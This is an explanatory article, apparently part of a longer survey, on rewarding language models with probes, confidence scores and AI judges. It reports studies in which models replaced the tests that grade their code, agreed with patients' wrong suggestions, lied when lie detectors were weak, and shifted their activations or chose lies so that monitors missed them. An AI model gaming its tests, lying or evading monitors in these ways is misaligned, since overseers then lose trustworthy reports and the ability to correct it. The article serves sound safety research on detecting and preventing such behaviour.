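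Neither rule is universal, though. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration, and that label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less extreme probabilities, reduces the harm. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to predict chance events, with a reward based on the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Two algorithms, PPO and RLOO, left the models well calibrated, but a third, GRPO, made them very overconfident because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov left this step out, and calculate that including it would have shifted their threshold for bluffing.

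Grading schemes can encourage overconfidence too. Most benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected score. Penalizing wrong answers can discourage guessing, but it can also make a model abstain too often. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a small model received 1 for a right answer to a school mathematics problem, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. It was right 70% of the time at the start, so answering and abstaining should have the same expected score when λ = 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The model kept answering when the penalty was somewhat above this, but with a much larger penalty it learned to say "I don't know" to almost everything, including problems it could solve.

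## What happens when the signal becomes part of the reward?

Training that ignores a probe can still move the signal it reads. If developers add the probe's score to the reward, training pushes on that score directly. In its simplest form, the reward is

reward = task reward + w × probe score

The weight w sets how much the score counts in the reward. It is positive when the score measures a desirable property, such as the truth of a statement, and negative when the score should act as a penalty, for example on reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. Probes are attractive mostly because they take little compute, whereas checking every claim in a long answer otherwise takes a person or a compute-intensive model.

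### Three ways to improve a score

Suppose a probe scores a model's answers for dishonesty and the developer penalises high scores during training. The scores can fall because the model becomes more honest. They can also fall because the model shifts to lies that the probe would have missed even before training, or because its activations change so that the probe gives the same lie a lower score.

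A researcher can separate the change in activations from the changes in the text by running the new answers through both the original model and the trained one:

text effect = original model's score on new answers − original model's score on old answers

representation drift = trained model's score on new answers − original model's score on new answers

The text effect and the representation drift add up to the whole change in the score. Suppose the average score was 0.9 before training and is 0.2 afterwards, but the original model's activations on the new answers give 0.6. The text effect is −0.3 and the representation drift is −0.4. The −0.3 could reflect more honesty or better-hidden lies, and distinguishing between them requires evidence other than this probe's scores, such as a human check or a test suite.

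A developer can keep drift out of the reward by always computing the score with a frozen copy of the original model. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used a probe to reward a model for writing useful training problems, points out that the reward then depends only on the text, so the model gains nothing by shifting its own activations. But the model still chooses the text, so a frozen copy doesn't fix blind spots.

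*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of a penalty on the model's weights into two terms. One changes which texts the model produces, and the other changes the score of a given text. As a halfway measure, developers can score the trained model's own activations but drop the second term, so that training never adjusts the weights directly to lower a given text's score. The activations still change as the weights do, so drift is less likely but still possible.

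### Rewarding a model for fixing its hallucinations

The best-known success comes from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to deal with its own hallucinations, or made-up claims:

1. The model writes a long answer to a question on a subject such as biology or law.
2. One probe finds the factual claims in the answer, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be false.
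3. For each suspect claim, the model chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes the retraction or correction.
4. Two more probes score what it wrote, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The researchers trained the probes on verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. During reinforcement learning, the reward probes were applied to the activations of the frozen original model. The researchers multiplied the probe's score by ratings for legibility and relevance, so a response that scored well on the probe but made no sense would receive little reward.

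The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model initially making fewer false claims, and 13 from its retractions and corrections. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the corrections into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The 58% reduction therefore depends on running the probes whenever the model is in use and choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections each time. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections but without the new training, the original model's hallucinations fell by roughly 31%.

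Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't get its result by saying less. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

To test whether the probes were still valid, Prasad and colleagues used them to pick the best of 32 corrections, once with the original model's activations and once with the trained model's. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were essentially the same, so training had not disrupted the probes' ranking of candidates, at least in the one training run they checked. This doesn't show that the scores still matched the actual success rates, because probes can rank candidates correctly even when a fixed score cutoff no longer works. Gemini also supplied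 the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so a consistent error by Gemini could go unnoticed throughout the experiment, although the researchers audited its grades by hand. They conclude that in this case learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe, and say that further optimisation might change this.

Placing the probe on a separate model also keeps drift out of the reward. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a probe on a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model to judge whether answers to science questions met a list of criteria. Training another model on the probe's scores raised the average grade of its answers from 0.232 to 0.643. Using the written verdicts of an 8-billion-parameter judge as the reward raised the average to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

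### Rewarding confidence

Some researchers skip the probe and reward a model for being confident. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. It compares the model's probabilities for the next token with a uniform distribution, in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely:

self-certainty at one token = −(1/V) × sum of log(V × p) over the whole vocabulary

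Here V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and p is the probability of each. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0, probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 2.08. The reward is the average of this value over the response and doesn't depend on the correct answer.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, once with this reward and once with a reward for correct answers. The table shows the results on two mathematics benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that the training didn't cover.

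| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward for self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Using the model's confidence as the reward worked nearly as well as using the answer key on mathematics, and better on code. Some of this improvement probably comes from the model using its existing ability more reliably. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, largely because it produced repetitive nonsense when prompted in a chat format. After training, it scored 71.1%.

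In this work, when a fixed copy of the original model computed the self-certainty, the trained model learned to inflate its reward after about 100 updates. Its responses suddenly became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Training stayed stable when the current model scored itself. A fixed scorer keeps making the same errors, so the model has time to learn to exploit them.

The self-scoring version also fails with longer training. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested five such rewards on Qwen3-1.7B. Four used the model's token probabilities, and the fifth rewarded agreement with the most common of several sampled answers. With the agreement reward, the model at first kept pace with one trained on the answer key. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. The researchers varied the main training settings, and nearly every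 combination ended in decline. Even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Self-certainty and the agreement reward degraded more slowly.

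He and colleagues explain both the gains and the collapse with a short derivation. Let p be the probability that the model gives its favourite answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Training fully on the agreement reward would change p to

new p = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction. The formula doesn't take into account whether the answer is right, so the model becomes more certain of whatever it already preferred. This raises accuracy as long as those preferences are mostly correct, but entrenches errors where they aren't. When the researchers trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's main answer switched between right and wrong on only three.

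Even when the model trained on problems where the highest-reward answer was mostly wrong, it still reached the right answer on two problems it hadn't trained on. Training on small datasets also avoided the collapse, so the researchers recommend confidence rewards for brief adaptation to a particular set of problems. *No Free Lunch* (2025) found that internal rewards helped pretrained models early in training but did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

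Rewarding calibrated confidence is more promising in principle, but a model can exploit a badly designed reward here too. Suppose the only penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and answers honestly, its lowest average penalty is 0.21, which it gets by stating 30% confidence. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0%, the penalty is zero. Adding 1 point for a correct answer fixes this case, because the honest attempt then earns 0.30 − 0.21 = 0.09 on average and the deliberate error still earns nothing. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models did exploit some rewards in practice, and suggests restricting stated confidence to a range that stops just short of 0% and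 100%.

### When the judge shares the trained weights

If a model scores its own work, training can damage the scorer as well as exploit it. The clearest measurement comes from Chen and Pan (2026), who studied networks that both generate and interpret images in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*. They rewarded the network according to how strongly a judge would answer "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. In one version, the judge was a frozen copy of the network. In the other, it shared the weights being trained. Neither version passed gradients through the score.

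The score rose in both versions while the images got worse. On GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images match their prompts, the result fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal, but details no longer matched the prompts. For example, a cat that should have been looking out of a window faced the viewer, and a white truck became a van.

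The researchers had both judges score the same set of good and bad images throughout training. The frozen judge's AUROC stayed at 0.812 because its weights didn't change, while the shared judge's fell to 0.630, so sharing weights did make the judge worse at telling good images from bad. But most of the damage to the generated images also occurred with the frozen judge, so blind spots were the larger problem. A control that rewarded a different internal signal, the network's confidence in removing noise from an image, changed GenEval by at most 0.3 points, which shows that self-scoring doesn't always have this effect.

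The frozen judge also became less useful as the generator changed. The correlation between its scores and those of three outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Updating the judge on its own labels brought only brief recoveries, which weakened in each of five rounds.

Chen and Pan got much better results by letting the judge follow the generator for the first 250 steps, then freezing it and having the outside judges score about one image in 16. This beat having outside judges score every image. These are image models, so the size of each effect may differ in language models. The experiment still helps explain the opposite result for self-certainty, where the frozen scorer did worse. Because a frozen scorer can become outdated and a shared one can become corrupted, training needs some independent evidence about quality to guard against both problems.

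### Penalising what a monitor flags

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) published the most detailed study of penalties, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three training environments with flawed rewards and trained Qwen3-4B in them without written reasoning.

| Environment | Intended task | Flaw in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | The model can replace the tests that grade its program |
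| Medical chat | Answer a patient's question as a physician would | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half credit |
| Biography | Write a paragraph about a historical figure | Adding facts can raise the reward even when many are false |

The model learned to exploit these flaws even though no prompt or earlier training encouraged it to. The researchers ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which matters because reward hacking can appear early in one run and late in another. In the coding environment, where they did most of their tests, every unmonitored run on the standard problems ended in reward hacking. They counted a run as hacking if exploits outnumbered correct answers or if the model had almost stopped producing correct answers.

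The monitor was either a probe on the activations of the model in training, fitted to related examples from outside the environment, or a much larger language model, Qwen3 235B, which judged the text. The simplest approach was to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flagged a response, but most runs still ended in reward hacking. The model trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than before training, and the one trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before.

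Wong and colleagues also ran the probe on the original model's activations to find out why the penalty had failed. The model first settled into exploits that the probe already missed, and its activations shifted only after reward hacking had become common. Someone who examined only the finished model would see a large drift in its representations and might wrongly blame it for the whole failure. The drift is still worrying because an ordinary penalty caused it, without adjusting the weights directly through the probe, and because it might affect other tools that read the same activations.

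A probe trained on hacks from the environment itself did better. The researchers trained it on examples from three unmonitored runs, then repeated those runs with the probe as a monitor. None of the repeats ended in reward hacking, and the average drift was zero. With new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the average drift was −0.32, about as large as with the original probe. Good behaviour at the end of training therefore does not show that the monitor still works.

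### Why random errors can be better than systematic ones

Real monitors make mistakes in patterns that training can exploit. To measure how much this matters, Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by flipping some of the true labels at random. Artificial monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards in the coding environment show why. A program earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 3 if it passes the tests, so a successful hack earns 3.5. An alarm costs 3. When hacking typically took off, the model could solve about 35% of the problems honestly. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected rewards are

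hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term in the second line is the reward lost to false alarms. Honest work earns more reward than hacking, and because the errors are random, the model can't improve its odds by choosing a particular kind of hack.

A real monitor with the same average accuracy may catch some kinds of hack much less often than others. If it catches one kind only half the time, that kind earns 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 on average, more than the 1.25 for honest work. The same is true of any hack the monitor catches less than 75% of the time. The average accuracy before training doesn't show this, because it combines the hacks the model will abandon with the ones it will keep.

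Random errors alone don't solve the problem. By the same arithmetic, a 70%-accurate monitor leaves hacking at 1.4 and honest attempts at 0.65. If such a monitor could do as well as the real ones, that mainly shows that the real ones performed badly.

The calculation also depends on how hard the problems are. If the model could solve only 20% of them, an honest attempt would earn 0.8, the same as hacking. On easier problems, an honest attempt would earn more than hacking. Easier problems also reduced hacking when there was no monitor. On a set where the model could solve about half the problems at the start, 60% of unmonitored runs ended in reward hacking, compared with 100% on the standard set.

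### Stronger penalties, dropped samples and better judges

A weak or rare penalty did little, because the model could incur the penalty and keep hacking. Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also produced more drift. When Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, 40% of runs degenerated, with the model learning to give wrong answers that kept the score low instead of doing the task.

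The mildest option was to drop flagged samples from training. The model gets neither reward nor penalty for them, so it has no direct incentive to change how the probe scores a flagged answer. This completely prevented representation drift. It didn't prevent all hacking, because the hacks that the probe missed stayed in the training data and earned their full reward. Dropping samples had no benefit when the monitor was a text judge.

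Choosing a better judge helped, but tests before training poorly predicted which judge would be better. Four language models judged a fixed set of examples about equally well, but during training the more capable ones tended to stay accurate for longer. The model trained with GLM 5.1 as judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for the one trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped with Qwen but hurt with GLM.

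Adaptation to one judge also carried over to others. In three of the runs trained with the Qwen judge, the Qwen judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge held out of training is therefore only a partial safeguard if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

The researchers applied what they had learned to the other two environments. They lowered the alarm thresholds, used easier problems, dropped flagged samples when the monitor was a probe, and chose a stronger text judge. In medical chat, these changes cut reward hacking by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, down to the level of a model trained without the flaw. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. For biographies, the improved judge cut reward hacking by 86.2 points, almost eliminating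 it, but the improved probe cut it by only 9 points. That probe had detected 68% of the false claims in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared once hacking rose sharply.

These results come from one small model and flaws that the researchers had planted and could detect perfectly. In a real training run, nobody has the true labels needed to count the hacks a monitor missed. The researchers also stress that no method removed reward hacking completely without affecting performance, and that monitoring can't replace a well-designed reward.

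### When lie detectors produce honesty

In earlier work on lie detectors, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found a similar split between success and failure. They considered a company whose ordinary reviewers prefer a pleasing lie to an unwelcome truth when they don't notice the lie. A probe on the original model's activations flags suspected lies, and more careful reviewers check them. They simulated these reviewers for about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. In one example, a chief financial officer asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant can either report an embarrassing fault or deny it.

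In the simulation, an undetected lie is worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

On average, a lie is worth less than the truth once the detector catches more than a third of lies. If the detector's errors were random, even a fairly poor detector would therefore make honesty the better policy. But after GRPO training, Llama 3.1 8B lied in more than 85% of its answers if the detector had caught less than about 70% of lies before training. At a detection rate of 65%, the average lie is worth only 0.05, so the model must have learned to tell lies worth far more than that. The coding environment had the same weakness. The result also confirms that freezing the scorer isn't enough, since the detector never read the trained model's activations during labelling.

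GRPO generally produced honest models when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. It also did so with a detector that caught only about 70%, if training strongly penalized the model for moving away from the starting model. That penalty works only if the starting model is honest, and Llama had already been through training that encourages honesty. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts, so the model has less chance to discover which lies the detector misses. At realistic detection rates, DPO kept the rate of lying below 25%.

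Training that failed to make a model honest also left signs in the detector's scores. One model trained with a weak detector lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of these lies scored below the alarm threshold. But many scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them, though with more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave recommend additional monitoring that isn't used in training, to look for this kind of adaptation.

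### Training directly through a probe

The penalties discussed so far affect a model only through the answers it samples. A more direct method treats the probe as part of the network and adjusts the model's weights to lower the probe's score. Representation drift then becomes the easiest way to lower it. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), models trained this way against a fixed probe soon scored low on it but remained almost as harmful as before.

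Updating the probe after every training step changed the result. The models became much less harmful, and a similar procedure made Qwen3-14B more honest under pressure, with little loss of general ability. But the less harmful models rarely refused requests. They often reinterpreted them, as when a model answered a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb" chicken dish. That is safer than giving real instructions, but it isn't clear that the training taught the model to recognise harm and decline.

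After training, new probes could detect harmfulness and dishonesty about as well as they could in the original models, so the information had moved but was not lost. Fel and colleagues report the same for most of their experiments, which covered language models with up to 32 billion parameters. In their tests on reward hacking, training through the probe suppressed the hacking but badly degraded the original probe, and refitting the probe restored its performance. When training didn't pass through the probe's score, the original probe stayed largely reliable. This is more reassuring than the drift Wong and colleagues found under similar conditions. The difference suggests that the outcome depends on the task and the probe as well as the method.

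Fel and colleagues got lower harmfulness scores at the same level of general ability when they took the reward from a frozen copy than when they continuously updated the probes. The model trained with the frozen copy was also easier to monitor. Fel and colleagues avoid saying that a model "obfuscates" its activations, because the word implies an intention to hide. Training changes the weights in whatever way reduces the penalty, and sometimes the easiest way makes the probe stop tracking what it was trained to detect.

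### Should developers train on internal signals?

Some people think developers should never train on internal signals. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* attributes this view to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) and presents its own results as evidence against it. The objection is that internal signals are most valuable as a test the model has never trained on. If a model behaves well, a developer can still examine its activations for signs that something is wrong. Once training has penalised the model for triggering a probe, the probe could stop triggering either because the model has improved or because it now evades detection. Developers who train on written reasoning can still check the activations, but it's unclear what they could check after training on the activations themselves.

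Critics also worry that commercial pressure may lead a company to adopt a probe reward that improves its product, without first checking whether the reward has ruined the probes used for safety. They think the company should have to show that those probes still work, but in practice the burden of proof tends to fall on whoever suspects a problem.

Goodfire takes the opposite position. It wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each piece of training data, an aim it calls "intentional design". Part of its argument is that rewards based on output can't specify everything developers care about. For instance, a model that screens job applications might make acceptable decisions while relying on the applicants' gender, and the natural place to correct that is in its internal computation.

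In February 2026, Neel Nanda, a co-author of the reward-hacking study, defended research in this area as important, an argument that Wong and colleagues cite. Defending the research is different from recommending the method for the most advanced models. Supporters of the research point out that all training optimises some imperfect measure, and that nobody yet knows whether internal measures break more easily than others. "Model internals" covers many tools, so training against one probe may leave other probes or methods intact. Safety audits don't yet rely heavily on internal signals, so losing them would do less harm than critics assume.

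Researchers also disagree about whether developers should retrain the probe whenever it stops working. Repeated retraining may gradually teach the model to have activations that no probe can read, while a fixed probe would fail sooner but might leave the information readable by a new one. In the experiments with continuously updated probes, new probes still worked afterwards, which is evidence against this concern. But those experiments covered only a few properties and relatively short training, and the concern is about what happens when training against the probe continues for longer.

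Much of the dispute depends on which change is easiest for the model, because training tends to find the easiest way to raise the reward. A probe therefore only has to be harder to evade than the desired behaviour is to learn. For Gemma, retracting a doubtful claim was easy, and the probes held up. For Qwen3-4B, hacking was much easier than solving hard programming problems, and the penalties mostly failed. A developer can make hacking less favourable with easier problems, a more accurate monitor or a penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. Finding out whether these changes were enough still takes a check that wasn't used in training. Some judges lost accuracy even though they weren't used in training either, which suggests that the check should also work differently from the monitor, for example by running a program against tests the model can't alter.
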